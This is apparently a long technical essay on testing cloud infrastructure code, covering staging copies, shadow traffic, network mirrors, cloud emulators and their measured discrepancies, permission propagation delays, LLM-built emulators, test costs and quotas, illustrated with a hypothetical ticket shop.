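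The cleanup job was part of a safety programme, Code Orange: Fail Small, which was meant to replace risky manual changes with automated ones that stop when health measurements get worse. The programme was also building a way to return quickly to a known good state, but this wasn't ready in February. (Cloudflare has since announced that its resilience work is complete.) Hochstein thinks such gaps are unavoidable, because a known risk remains until the work to remove it is finished. He also considers cleanup inherently dangerous, because engineers must be certain that nobody still uses what they are deleting, although never cleaning up is also risky.

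### A fresh environment for every test

Teams can reduce the weaknesses of staging in several ways. One is to build a new copy from the same code for each test and destroy it afterward, rather than maintain a permanent copy. This removes the leftovers of earlier tests and manual edits, and it also tests whether the code can build the system.

Atlassian's Kubernetes team reports results from this method. It managed more than 22 clusters, or groups of machines, and deployed to all of them several times a day. For each change to the main version of the code, an automated pipeline built a cluster, ran the tests and tore the cluster down. The pipeline caught more than seven problems before they reached live clusters, all of which code review and manual testing had missed. Some were simple, such as a wrong name in a configuration file, and others were harder to diagnose, such as a new operating-system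 kernel that made existing settings misbehave. Atlassian doesn't report how many problems the pipeline missed.

Tearing the cluster down was the hard part. Terraform was slow and could fail if an interrupted build had damaged its record of what it had built. It also could not delete the machines that held the cluster's central database, because the team had protected them from deletion, just as in production. The team switched to aws-nuke, a tool that lists everything in an account and keeps trying to delete it until nothing is left, and teardown never failed in over 300 test builds. Although aws-nuke can skip resources that match a filter, Atlassian recommends using it only in a separate account with nothing important in it.

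The private network in these environments, its gateway to the company network, the certificates and the DNS zone all stayed in place between tests. The network and gateway were kept because attaching the gateway took about ten minutes. Another team also had to set up each gateway by hand, which limited how many tests could run at once. The pipeline didn't build these shared parts from scratch, so a faulty change to one of them might pass the tests.

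The larger limitation is that a fresh staging cluster lacks production's heavy traffic, old data and settings that someone changed hastily years ago.

### Production's data and traffic

A team can copy production data into staging. GitLab's *Database migration pipeline* describes automatic tests of database migrations in an environment that resembles production. For security reasons, only database maintainers have access to the pipeline. According to *Preproduction Deploys* (Carroll, Anand and Guo, 2021), the online education company Coursera copies its production databases every day and removes sensitive information. This protects users but can also remove data that would have caused a failure, such as a strangely formatted name or phone number.

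Coursera installs the new version of a component in production, beside the current one, and sends it only test requests. A label on each request routes it to the new version and to copies of the databases, while every other component it uses is the live one. An automated browser works through more than 400 tasks that users perform, and the new version can serve customers only if the tests pass.

Uber adopted a similar approach after its shared staging environment became unreliable, since one developer's bad change could break it for everyone (Uber, 2024, *Shifting E2E Testing Left at Uber*). Each proposed change now gets a short-lived test version that works with the live services, and each test also runs against the current version of the code. If both runs fail, the test or production is broken. If only the new version fails, the change is probably at fault. *Testing at Uber* (Tsui and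 Liu, 2024) reports that half of the company's code changes went through such tests. Incidents per 1,000 changes fell by 71 per cent in 2023, but Uber had no comparison group, so other improvements may account for some of the drop.

These results apply mainly to application code. Coursera and Uber can test one new component realistically because the infrastructure beneath it stays the same, which isn't true when the infrastructure itself changes. For example, Carroll and colleagues say their method isn't sufficient for upgrades to the service mesh, the layer that carries requests between components. For those, Coursera relies on longer reviews, rollback plans and one-off test set-ups. Likewise, the ticket shop could run a new price function beside the old one, but it couldn't put a new version of `shop-net` under its live servers for test requests only.

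Even when tests use live components, their requests differ from real traffic. Coursera launches at most one or two degrees in a typical month, but its tests create hundreds a day. Shadow testing sends a copy of real traffic to the new version while the old version keeps serving users. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* recommends this for testing both whether the new version behaves correctly and whether it scales.

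Grab, the South-East Asian transport and delivery company, uses shadow testing for programs that process continuous streams of data. It had found three kinds of fault that appeared in production but not in staging. The new version couldn't cope with the traffic, couldn't resume from the state that the old version had saved, or had a wrong setting for that environment. Each failure took the program down for about ten minutes, until the deployment system restored the old version. Now a shadow copy of the new version can first run in production for an hour, reading the same data but writing its results to separate storage. If it remains stable, the developer can deploy the new version. This test should reveal most problems with traffic, but not whether the new version has permission to write to the real storage. Grab doesn't explain whether the shadow copy starts from the old version's saved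 state.

Some work can't be tested by repeating production requests. When Netflix changed the interface through which its apps fetch data, it replayed requests to compare the old and new systems. It couldn't use this method for caching, the logging of users' actions, or requests that weren't idempotent, meaning that repeating them could have further effects. A shadow copy of the ticket shop would have the same problem with payments, because processing a real order again would charge the customer twice. *Tap compare testing for service migration*, a guide to shadow testing, doesn't cover background workers and message queues, although they need migrating too. Uber's safeguards also limit what can be tested. They keep test versions out of leader election, in which copies of a service choose one to coordinate them, so work that only the leader does probably goes untested.

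The methods therefore remove different differences:

| Difference from production | Fresh copy from the same code | Copied production data | Shadow traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | remains, as the copy starts empty | mostly gone, except for sensitive fields | gone for incoming data, may remain for stored data |
| Scale | remains, unless the team pays for a full-size copy | gone for the amount of data only | gone if the shadow copy is full-size |
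| Traffic | remains | remains | gone, except for requests that can't run twice |
| Permissions | partly gone: same rules, different account | remains | gone for reading, remains for writing elsewhere |
| Accumulated history | gone from the test copy, remains in production | gone for the data, remains for the infrastructure | mostly remains, as the shadow copy is new |
| Background jobs | remains unless a test runs them | realistic records, but a test must run the jobs | remains for jobs that start on a timer |

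Of these methods, copied data would have given Cloudflare the best chance of catching its bug, because the copy would have contained thousands of prefixes in use. Cloudflare would still have had to run the job on the copy and count the prefixes afterwards. Shadow traffic wouldn't have helped, because customer requests didn't start the job.

### Tencent's mirror of a live network

None of the methods in the table reproduces the accumulated history of the infrastructure. Large network operators have come closest, by running emulated copies of their own networks. Microsoft built one, CrystalNet, for Azure. Data Center Knowledge reported that CrystalNet revealed more than 50 bugs in the tools and scripts for one migration, and that several of them could have caused an outage.

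Miao and colleagues object that CrystalNet starts from a fixed snapshot of the network and leaves out real traffic. Tencent's MirrorNet tracks production continuously. It saves a full snapshot of the network every hour and records each change in between, so engineers can rebuild the network as it was at any second. The emulated routers run the same software and configuration as the production routers, and a copy of the production controller sets the traffic's routes. The emulated network therefore includes an odd setting on one router in the fourth plane, even if no one knows about it.

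MirrorNet's emulated routers can handle only a tiny fraction of the real traffic, which reaches hundreds of gigabits per second on some routes, so MirrorNet gives the controller recorded traffic figures instead of sending the traffic itself. These figures are enough to test the controller's decisions, but not to find faults inside a router's chips or operating system.

Miao and colleagues report that nearly 100 per cent of network changes succeeded after engineers had tried them in MirrorNet. They count a change as successful if it passes a further round of testing before full deployment, so the figure isn't a success rate in production. It is still good evidence that MirrorNet finds faults that engineers used to miss. Tencent could build MirrorNet because it operates the network and can record every change. The ticket shop has no such record of the network that `shop-net` runs on, because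 its provider owns that network.

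## Provider behaviour that cannot be reproduced locally

When Terraform creates the `receipts` bucket, it sends a request to the cloud provider, which handles it with software that only the provider's engineers can read. To test the change on a laptop, a developer needs a substitute for that software, and whoever writes the substitute has to infer how the original behaves without seeing its code.

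A program can check an emulator against the provider's API specification, a machine-readable file that lists each operation with its parameters and error codes. *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (Mazhar, Alam et al., 2025) reports large gaps in these files. The specification for Blob, Azure's file storage service, constrains the values of only 63 of 107 parameters. It doesn't describe behaviour, such as whether an operation has finished by the time the API responds. Providers also publish far more detailed documentation for human readers, but a program can't readily check an emulator against prose.

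The provider can also change the service while the customer's code stays the same. Terra, a research platform that uses Google's cloud, told its users in *Delays in Google IAM permissions propagating* that Google had changed how permissions spread through its systems, and that new workspaces could now be inaccessible for a couple of minutes or, in rare cases, a few hours. An emulator written before the change would not have had these delays.

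### Mocks, emulators and the real service

A mock is a stand-in that a developer programs with answers for a particular test. If the shop's code requests a receipt, the mock returns a prepared one, and the test checks that the code made the right request. The mock has no bucket behind it, so code that deletes the receipt and requests it again gets whatever answer the developer prepared.

An emulator keeps track of earlier requests, so it returns an error for a deleted receipt, as the real service would. Developers can switch between the emulator and the real service by changing an address in a settings file. Microsoft maintains Azurite, an emulator for Azure's storage services, and the company LocalStack makes an emulator of the same name for many AWS services. Both run on a single machine, and much of what they create is only a record. For a virtual server, that record may contain just a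 name, a location and the status "running".

LocalStack tells prospective customers that "what works locally works in production". Mazhar and colleagues tested how far that is true.

### Azurite and LocalStack compared with the real clouds

The researchers used differential testing, which means sending the same calls to two systems and comparing the results. A program generated sequences of calls, varied their parameters, and learned which operations had to come before others. It made the calls through the providers' own software libraries, as most developers do, because these libraries block some invalid requests before they reach the service. After each call, the researchers compared the response codes and error messages. They also compared some of the stored data, such as the number of files before and after.

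They found differences in 94 of the 255 operations they tested (the paper calls each operation an API):

| Service | Emulator | Operations | Operations with a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob (files) | Azurite | 72 | 31 (43%) |
| Azure Table (simple database) | Azurite | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| Azure Queue (messages) | Azurite | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| AWS S3 (files) | LocalStack | 97 | 33 (34%) |
| AWS DynamoDB (database) | LocalStack | 53 | 27 (51%) |
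| Total | | 255 | 94 (37%) |

The emulators' developers had certified 37 of the 94 faulty operations as fully supported. LocalStack has five ways of certifying an operation, and 22 of its faulty operations had passed all five. One of these methods is snapshot testing, which LocalStack (2022) introduced to check its emulator's compatibility with AWS. Such checks cover particular parameter values, but many discrepancies appear only with other values.

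Of the 98 discrepancies the researchers catalogued, 45 could cause a false alarm, where the emulator rejects something the cloud accepts. Another 35 could let faulty code through, and 18 produced an unhelpful or wrong error message. Seven of the discrepancies were invisible in the response. For example, when the researchers deleted an Azure container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket) and restored it, Azurite and Azure both reported success, but Azure brought back the old container while Azurite created a new, empty one. A team that rehearsed a recovery on Azurite would have to look inside the container to notice.

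The researchers then ran ten open-source projects' existing tests, 893 of which call cloud services, on both the emulators and the real services. Across five of the projects, 100 tests gave different results, and 96 of those passed on the emulator but failed on the real cloud.

That ratio looks worse than the 45 false alarms and 35 unsafe passes in the catalogue, and I think selection explains part of it.

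Nine of the ten projects routinely test on emulators, so their developers would already have noticed most false alarms and worked around them. The unsafe passes remained because nothing had drawn attention to them. Of the 100 tests, 79 come from one project, DurableTask, Microsoft's library for long-running workflows. How much a project is affected depends on which operations it uses, and the projects' tests left 62 of the 105 Azure operations unused.

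The study covered application tests on five popular storage and database services. Infrastructure code also creates networks, firewalls and permissions, which emulators tend to cover less well, so 37 per cent is probably not too high for infrastructure code. Mazhar and colleagues also left out performance and recovery from failures, because nobody expects a local emulator to reproduce them.

### Why the emulators differ

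Defects in the software, nearly all of them in the emulators, account for 45 of the 98 discrepancies. Many are missing features, especially in LocalStack's version of DynamoDB. The team also found ten bugs in the emulators, of which the developers had confirmed six and fixed five by publication. Two further bugs were in the cloud itself. When a program asked Azure for an absurdly long lease (a temporary lock), Azure returned an internal server error. Azurite correctly rejected the value, but its response still did not match what would happen in production.

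Another 32 discrepancies come from incomplete specifications. For example, Azure requires a lease's identifier to have a certain format, but the specification omits this rule and Azurite accepts any text. More seriously for infrastructure code, the emulators often accepted requests that the real services would reject as unauthorised. The documentation usually mentions the authorisation requirement, but in prose, and much of the emulators' code is generated from the specification.

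The remaining 21 concern behaviour that the specifications don't address. Some involve settings that nobody has set. If a program requests the status of a policy that doesn't exist, S3 returns a "not found" error, but LocalStack returns success with an empty policy. A script that creates the policy only after a "not found" error would create it on AWS and skip it on LocalStack.

The others involve timing, and the deletion of an Azure container shows how they arise. Suppose the shop keeps its receipts on Azure, and a script deletes the `receipts` container and creates it again with the same name:

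1. The script requests the deletion. Azure and Azurite both respond with code 202, "Accepted".
2. Azurite has already deleted the container by then. Azure has only marked it for deletion and will remove the contents later, in the background.
3. The script requests a new container called `receipts`. Azurite creates it. Azure returns code 409, "Conflict", because the old container is still being deleted.
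4. If the script treats this as a failure, it stops. The old container is gone and there is no new one.

A DurableTask test called `CreateTaskHub` failed this way on Azure but always passed on Azurite. An infrastructure tool follows the same sequence whenever it replaces a container and keeps the name.

According to Microsoft's *Delete Container*, a deleted container's name stays unavailable for at least 30 seconds, and for longer if the service is still processing the request. Mazhar and colleagues note that the time depends on how much there is to delete, so a test container with three receipts may be a poor guide to one with four years of receipts. The documentation isn't a complete guide either. Microsoft states that all other operations return "not found" during the deletion, but the researchers sometimes received a success response or a conflict, depending on timing.

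### Defects that can be fixed and differences that remain

LocalStack's developers can add the missing features, and Azurite's can check the format of a lease identifier. They can also imitate the slow deletion by keeping the name unavailable for 30 seconds. An emulator could be better than the cloud for finding bugs here, because it could return the conflict on every first attempt and so expose any script that doesn't retry.

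An emulator cannot determine how long a deletion will take on Azure, because that depends on the contents of the container and on the provider's own systems, neither of which is available locally. Emulators also differ from the cloud in capacity. A stress test in the Orleans project used up LocalStack's network connections but passed on AWS. Mazhar and colleagues consider such differences inherent and advise against running stress tests on emulators at all.

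Researchers disagree about how much help to expect from providers with the fixable part. Mazhar and colleagues spoke to providers and found strong incentives to improve emulators, since a good one attracts developers to the service. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers would rather have customers test on the real cloud, because customers pay to use it. Azurite's existence gives some support to the more optimistic view. However, one major provider told Mazhar's team that the engineers who build an emulator are often not those who build the service, and that the emulator engineers react to changes after they are made.

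### Permissions that take effect late

Like deletion, a change to permissions can finish after the API has responded. Permission changes matter more than deletion for infrastructure code because almost every resource depends on permissions. Large cloud services keep copies of their data on many machines, and a change reaches some copies later than others (eventual consistency).

HashiCorp's *Retries and Waiters*, a guide for developers of Terraform's AWS plugin, gives a typical case. Terraform creates a role, attaches a policy to it, and then uses the role in a new function on Lambda, AWS's service for running code. The third request can fail even though the order is correct and AWS has accepted the first two. The error can be that the role doesn't exist, that Lambda isn't allowed to use it, or that the role lacks permissions.

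The plugin handles this by retrying for up to two minutes, a limit HashiCorp based on years of experience with AWS. This is usually enough, but not always. In *Eventual consistency for aws_iam_role_policy*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, dinvlad described having to apply the same code twice, a minute or two apart, before it worked. Declaring that one resource depended on the other didn't help, because that makes Terraform send the requests in the right order but doesn't make the policy take effect sooner.

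Providers publish rough figures for some of these delays. The figures in this table come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* and AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, which covers the service that manages encryption keys:

| Change | Typical delay | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an access policy (Google) | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Add or remove a member of a group (Google) | several minutes | hours or longer |
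| Change an encryption key (AWS) | less than a few seconds | several minutes |

Delays in removing access are more dangerous than delays in granting it, because a late grant causes a failure that an engineer investigates, while a late removal causes no error and leaves the access in place. Google warns that people may still be able to use a role after an administrator revokes it, and that removals from a group generally take longer to propagate than additions. Suppose the ticket shop tests its procedure for departing staff on an emulator that applies the change at once. The test passes, but in production a former employee may still be able to read customers' receipts for hours.

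AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* recommends verifying that a change has spread before production depends on it. One successful check is weak evidence that the change has spread, because the next request may reach a machine that still has the old data. HashiCorp's library therefore has an option to wait until the expected value has come back several times in a row.

AWS warns that a command sent just after a virtual server or similar resource is created may return an error saying the resource doesn't exist. When Terraform gets this error while reading a resource, the resource could be new or it could have been deleted. In HashiCorp's sample code, the plugin retries if it has just created the resource. Otherwise it treats the resource as deleted and removes it from Terraform's record. If the error was out of date and the resource still exists, the next plan would propose creating a second copy.

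HashiCorp's developers test the plugin on real AWS accounts, but even there they can't reliably produce these errors. A developer may add a retry, see the test pass and conclude that the retry fixed the problem, when the permission had propagated faster on that run. An emulator with deliberate delays would test the retry better than AWS does, if its author knew which operations to delay and which errors to return.

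### Emulators generated from documentation

Moto is an open-source library that imitates AWS and supplies part of LocalStack. AWS has more than 240 services, some with hundreds of operations, and Bhatnagar and colleagues counted how many of these Moto covers.

| AWS service | Operations | Covered by Moto |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 (virtual servers and networks) | 571 | 177 (31%) |
| DynamoDB (database) | 57 | 39 (68%) |
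| Network Firewall | 45 | 5 (11%) |
| EKS (managed Kubernetes) | 58 | 15 (26%) |
| Total | 731 | 236 (32%) |

The share of operations Moto supports understates how well it serves a typical user, since developers add popular operations first. But for Network Firewall, Moto could create a firewall and not delete it, so a test couldn't remove what it had created. Moto also implemented some operations incorrectly. For example, it let users delete a private network that still had an internet gateway attached, which AWS rejects.

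Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model write the emulator from the provider's documentation. A model makes many mistakes when it writes the emulator as ordinary code, so they require it to describe each resource as a state machine, which is a set of stored values and the operations that may change them. Operations are built from only four kinds of step: reading a value, writing a value, checking a condition, and calling an operation on another resource.

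One example is a state machine for a public internet address that a customer can attach to a network card. Its stored values include the address's region and the attached card, if any. To attach a card, the state machine checks that the card is in the same region, calls the card's own "attach" operation, and stores the link. Before deleting the address, it checks that no card is attached. Engineers write an interpreter once, and it runs these state machines as an emulator.

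The narrow format makes some errors easy to catch automatically, such as an operation that should only describe a resource but changes it, or one that deletes a network while it still contains other resources. The last stage, alignment, compares the emulator with the real cloud. A program generates sequences of calls that violate the conditions in each state machine one at a time. If the emulator and the cloud respond differently, the language model receives the difference and determines whether to correct the emulator.

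The prototype covered all 45 Network Firewall operations, but this means only that it had some response to each call. The team therefore also tested its accuracy on 12 sequences of calls, and it matched AWS on 11. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote an emulator directly as code, which matched AWS on 3. Among other errors, the directly written emulator reported success when asked to start a server that was already running, and it allowed a subnet smaller than AWS permits.

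The gap between the two methods is convincing, but 12 sequences are too few to make the score reliable. Even if they were a random sample, 11 matches would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 62 per cent to nearly 100. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that the emulator depends entirely on alignment where the documentation is thin. They aim alignment at the most frequently used paths and don't claim it is complete, because the number of possible programs is unlimited.

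Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, suggests using such an emulator to train AI agents that manage infrastructure, but agents trained this way would also learn the emulator's errors.

### Repairing an emulator with agents

Keeping an emulator accurate by hand has become harder to fund. In March 2026, LocalStack replaced its free open-source edition with a single version that requires an account, citing the growing complexity of the work. InfoQ (2026) reported that users were discussing alternatives, including Moto, a new emulator called Vera, and using AI agents to build an emulator.

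Alchemy, which makes an infrastructure-as-code tool, describes in *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* how its agents write tests for each kind of resource and run them on real AWS. The company then runs the same tests on its own copy of Floci, an open-source AWS emulator. When a test passes on AWS but fails on the emulator, an agent corrects the emulator. The agents may not relax a test to make it pass. One test failed because AWS delivered the first part of a function's output before the function had finished, while Floci held all the output until the end. An agent then fixed the emulator.

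By the time of the report, 396 tests passed on the emulator, covering 219 kinds of resource in about 39 AWS services, and the agents had made corrections in about 30 services. Floci advertises that its emulator passes all 1,925 of its compatibility tests. The two figures may refer to different versions, but a perfect score on one set of tests seems to predict little about results on another.

Alchemy also lists the absence of eventual-consistency delays as an advantage of working locally, but this is a difference from AWS that the tests fail to detect. A test that has to pass on AWS must tolerate late permissions, usually by waiting and retrying, so it also passes on an emulator where permissions take effect at once. Agents that fix only failing tests will therefore never add the delay to the emulator, and a developer who forgets to retry will see code work locally that may fail on AWS.

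### A language model in place of the service

*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to replace one part of a system at a time and answer each request sent to that part during the test. Zhang tried this in 110 scenarios on small demonstration systems, such as an online sock shop, whose parts call each other over a network. A scenario counted as a success only if the responses had the right values as well as the right format.

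The model succeeded in 93 per cent of the scenarios when its prompt included the source code of the part it replaced. For example, it correctly declined a payment of $100.01 because the code set a limit of $100. A tool that replayed recorded responses approved the payment because it had never recorded a refusal. The model's success rate fell to 18 per cent when it had only the calling program and a summary of past traffic.

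A stronger model would help little. Zhang gave two stronger models the 90 scenarios that had failed without source code, and together they solved 11. Showing the original model one example response for each operation worked much better, raising its success rate from 18 to 40 per cent. The original model had lacked information that a stronger model can't work out by reasoning alone.

Customers of AWS or Azure don't have the source code, so their position is closer to the 18 per cent case. They would probably do better, though, because they have thousands of pages of documentation, which Zhang's model lacked. But documentation wouldn't help with everything. One of the hardest parts to imitate without source code was a user service whose existing accounts the model couldn't see. The provider likewise holds data that no customer can see, such as which bucket names other customers have taken.

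### Behaviour that nobody has observed

All these methods compare an emulator with behaviour that someone has recorded, documented or read in source code. A match covers only the calls that someone tried, under the conditions at the time. Mazhar and colleagues designed a tool called ET to account for this limit. In one of its modes, ET runs a test on the emulator and accepts the result only if the same sequence of calls, with the same parameters and responses, has already matched the real cloud. Otherwise it repeats the test on the cloud. Even this can fail when timing matters, because a permission may take longer to spread than it did when the match was recorded.

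Statistics can extend observations to untested cases only under strict conditions. If *n* randomly chosen cases all match, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of mismatches is below roughly 3/*n*. For Alchemy's 396 tests, that would be about 0.8 per cent, but the bound doesn't apply because nobody drew the tests at random from what customers do, and the agents changed the emulator until it passed them. The formula also assumes that the service stays the same, which the provider doesn't promise.

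A different approach is to test the code against every kind of response the provider is allowed to give, rather than try to predict the exact one. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) does this for applications that depend on other services. It reads the specification and generates varied responses, including errors, timeouts and valid answers that the current service never gives. Across ten applications it exposed 119 distinct server errors, compared with 60 for an established testing tool that used the developers' own mocks or live services. Code that passes such a test should also handle many future changes to the service, even if nobody predicted them.

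The method misses any behaviour that the specification omits, and cloud specifications don't state that a deletion may still be running or that a permission may take effect late. Mazhar and colleagues suggest that providers could close this gap by publishing an executable model of each service, which would serve as both specification and emulator. Amazon already checks part of S3's storage software against such models internally. A published model could include every outcome the provider permits, observed or not, so the ticket shop could test its code against a slow deletion before encountering one. The shop would still have to trust the provider to keep the real service's behaviour within the model's limits, because only the provider can check that.

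## Cost, waiting time and quotas

Testing on the real cloud avoids the inaccuracies of an emulator. For small systems, cost is a weak reason not to do this, and waiting time is a much stronger one. People who work on emulators nevertheless usually object to the cost. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe testing against the cloud as expensive and potentially slow, and Mazhar and colleagues also call extensive testing there expensive.

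### What a test run costs

Mazhar and colleagues measured the cost of running the cloud tests for Orleans, a Microsoft project. Its 189 cloud tests make more than 120,000 calls to Azure's storage services. Running them all 500 times, which they consider reasonable for a large project, cost $74.50, or about 15 cents a run. A company with enough changes to need 500 runs every day would pay about $27,000 a year, which is small compared with what it would pay its engineers.

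At these prices, there is little money to save. ET, the researchers' tool for deciding which tests need the real cloud, avoided at most 29.6 per cent of the calls for Orleans. If every call costs the same, that saves between four and five cents a run. For other projects, the maximum ranged from none of the calls to all of them. The researchers tried ET on only five versions of each project because their cloud education credits were limited, so the price matters to some people.

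Storage calls are easy to test because they are cheap and quick. But infrastructure tests create databases and network equipment, which can take minutes to become available and which the provider bills by time.

### Fifty test cycles for the ticket shop

Suppose each test builds `shop-net` and `orders-db` on AWS, checks them and deletes them. The database has two processors and 4 GB of memory. In November 2026, Bytebase's *Burstable (T-family) medium instances compared* listed this size at $47 a month, or about 6.4 cents an hour. The network needs a public address and a NAT gateway, which lets servers in a private network reach the internet. AWS's price list, *Amazon VPC*, gives 4.5 cents an hour for the gateway and half a cent an hour for the address.

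Huawei Cloud's *How Long Does It Take to Create an RDS for PostgreSQL Instance?* gives a creation time of 5 to 7 minutes for a managed database, and AWS probably takes about as long. If creation takes 7 minutes, the tests 10 and deletion 5, one test cycle takes 22 minutes.

Billing rules affect the cost of short tests. According to AWS's *On-Demand DB instances for Amazon RDS*, AWS bills a database by the second from when it becomes available until it is deleted, with a 10-minute minimum. AWS charges a full hour for the gateway, even if the customer deletes it after 22 minutes.

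| Resource | One cycle | 50 cycles | Left running for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | $0.016 | $0.80 | $47 |
| NAT gateway | $0.045 | $2.25 | $33 |
| Public address | $0.002 | $0.09 | $4 |
| Total | $0.063 | $3.14 | $84 |

The table leaves out storage and traffic, which would add little to the cost of a 22-minute cycle. Fifty complete cycles cost about $3, less than half the price of 50 runs of the Orleans tests, but they take more than 18 hours when run one after another. A developer who waits for each result gets about 20 attempts in a working day, whereas unit tests finish in seconds.

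Cost becomes a stronger argument against a test copy as the copy grows. Adding a standby roughly doubles the price of the database, and a load test needs machines as large as production's. A team that keeps a full-size copy running all the time pays for a second production system.

Running the cycles in parallel saves time but not money, and quotas limit how many can run at once. AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud endpoints and quotas* lists default limits of five private networks per region and five NAT gateways per zone. Even in an otherwise empty account, the 50 cycles would have to run in ten batches of five, which would take 3 hours 40 minutes. Gateways still being deleted count towards the limit, so a new batch can't start until the previous batch's gateways are fully deleted. AWS will raise both limits on request.

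### What failed tests leave behind

The more serious expense, shown in the last column of the table, is resources left running after a test. If one test fails to clean up and nobody notices for a month, the leftovers cost $84, as much as about 1,300 successful cycles. Stopping the database instead of deleting it saves only part of its cost, because AWS still charges for storage and backups. AWS also charges the same for a public IP address whether or not it is in use.

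Terraform has a built-in test command that creates real resources and then tries to destroy them. HashiCorp's *terraform test command* warns that this can cost money and advises teams to use separate test accounts that they can safely empty regularly. The command keeps its record of these resources in memory, so if the process is killed midway, the record is probably lost.

After an infrastructure test, the clean-up report can miss leftover resources or list ones that never existed. HashiCorp's *Sweepers*, a guide for developers of Terraform plugins, says that tests can report the destruction of every resource when some remain, because of temporary faults in providers' APIs or mistakes in the resource code or the test. Sweepers are programs that delete these leftovers. In *Terraform Test error is unclear when you hit service quota*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, drewmullen1 described a test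 that hit the limit on private networks. Terraform warned that it had left behind a network that might have an ongoing cost, but that network had never existed.

### Room in the test account, none in production

The same quotas can stop a correct change in production after it has passed every test. AWS's *Quotas and constraints for Amazon RDS* lists a default limit of 40 databases per account in each region. Amazon's Aurora, Neptune and DocumentDB databases also count towards the 40, so a team can reach the limit because colleagues are using a different product.

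Suppose the shop shares its production account with several teams, which together have exactly 40 databases. A developer makes a change to `orders-db` that requires a forced replacement, meaning that the provider can make it only by deleting the database and creating a new one. Terraform can create the new resource before it destroys the old one, a feature that HashiCorp recommends for avoiding downtime. (Moving the orders across is a separate problem.)

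| | Test account | Production account |
|---|---|---|
| Databases before the change | 3 | 40 |
| While the old and new `orders-db` both exist | 4 | 41 |
| Databases after the change | 3 | 40 |
| Limit | 40 | 40 |

The change succeeds in the test account but fails in production, where AWS refuses to create the 41st database. Production is within its limit before the change and would be within it afterwards, so a review that compares only those two states would miss the problem. Deleting the old database first would avoid exceeding the limit of 40 but take the shop offline. The limit can also vary by region. The default in Mumbai is 20, so the same code could fail there with far fewer databases.

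A Terraform plan doesn't check this, but a team can. If an account has *n* databases, the plan creates *c* before deleting any, and the quota is *q*, the change needs

> n + c ≤ q

All three numbers are available beforehand. The check can still go out of date if another team creates a database before the apply.

Engineers can also test what the code does when it reaches a limit by first filling a test account to that limit. Five private networks are enough to reach the limit for that resource. This would show whether a failed apply leaves half-finished resources behind, but not how close production is to its own limit.

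A deployment can fail because the cloud provider has run out of machines, a shortage that doesn't appear in any list of quotas. The UK Ministry of Justice's *ElastiCache create failed*, a troubleshooting guide for its cloud platform, covers caches that AWS can't create because it has none of the requested machine type left in one zone. Terraform reports only that creation failed and leaves the reason blank. The code is correct, and the account may be well within its quota. A test the day before could easily have passed, since other customers may have taken the remaining machines overnight.

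### Tests that use up a shared limit

A test can also exhaust an API quota, because even a plan makes calls that count against it. Terraform's hosted service can automatically run a trial plan for every proposed code change to show reviewers its effects. HashiCorp's *Google API Error 429 Quota exceeded for Queries* describes teams whose automatic trial plans exceeded Google's limit of 1,200 requests a minute.

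For example, if a configuration has 400 network names and Terraform makes one request for each, three plans in the same minute use up the allowance. If production changes use the same Google credentials, these checks may then cause an urgent fix to fail. HashiCorp's suggestions include dividing the configuration into smaller parts, waiting longer between runs and using several sets of credentials. It also suggests turning off the automatic plans, but admits that this isn't always ideal because they reduce risk.

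Separate test and production accounts solve most of this problem on AWS, where resource quotas apply to each account and region. Fifty test databases in one account don't use any of the production account's quota. But the test of `orders-db` passed because it ran in a separate account, and only the production account was full. A team probably has to accept that such tests miss full quotas and check production's remaining quota separately, since it would be worse for tests to use up the quota that production needs to serve customers.

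### A working change with a larger bill

Excessive costs are harder to notice than quota limits, which make the apply fail and prompt someone to investigate. When a change costs too much, the resources still work and the tests pass, so the mistake appears only when someone looks at the bill.

Suppose an engineer restores an old backup of `orders-db` as a new database to look up past sales, then leaves it running. The backup uses version 12 of the database software PostgreSQL, for which standard support ended in February 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL pricing*, databases on that version, including restored backups, carry an extra charge of $0.10 per processor per hour in AWS's Ohio region. With two processors, the new database costs about $193 a month instead of $47. In March 2027 the extra charge doubles without anyone editing a file, bringing the total to about $339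 a month, seven times the normal price. In a test that kept the database for 15 minutes, the extra charge would have been five cents.

Network routes can have a similar effect. The shop's servers can reach the `receipts` bucket through the NAT gateway, which costs 4.5 cents per gigabyte, or through a gateway endpoint, a direct route to storage that AWS provides for free. If a developer rebuilds the network and forgets the endpoint, the files still arrive, because traffic goes through the NAT gateway instead. A test that sends one gigabyte costs 4.5 cents and passes. If production sends 10,000 gigabytes a month, the forgotten endpoint costs $450 a month.

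The cost of infrastructure is often a price multiplied by the amount of use and the length of time, and a test keeps use and time small. Some charges can't appear in a short test. For example, some databases cost extra when their average processor use over 24 hours exceeds a set level, and a 10-minute test barely affects that average.

It is hard to say how often such mistakes happen. The largest recent study, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), covers 349,156 pull requests, or proposed code changes, on GitHub. The researchers paired 2,645 of the AI agents' changes to Terraform code for AWS with human changes from the same project and about the same time, then searched both groups for six patterns that tend to waste resources. At least one pattern appeared in 10.4 per cent of the agents' changes and 10.3 per cent of the humans'.

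That is decent evidence that agents are no worse than people in this respect, but weak evidence about the effect on bills. The most common pattern by far was keeping Terraform's record on a local disk, which hardly affects the cost. The four patterns that could raise a bill directly were oversized machines, a fixed number of machines, disks with no rules for their lifetime, and logs kept for too long. Together they appeared in at most about 1.3 per cent of either group's changes. Barrak and colleagues stress that these patterns are not measurements of cost. Their detector analyses the code, so it can identify a large database but not whether the customer needs one that size. It also wouldn't flag the shop's missing endpoint, because leaving one out is an ordinary way to define a network.

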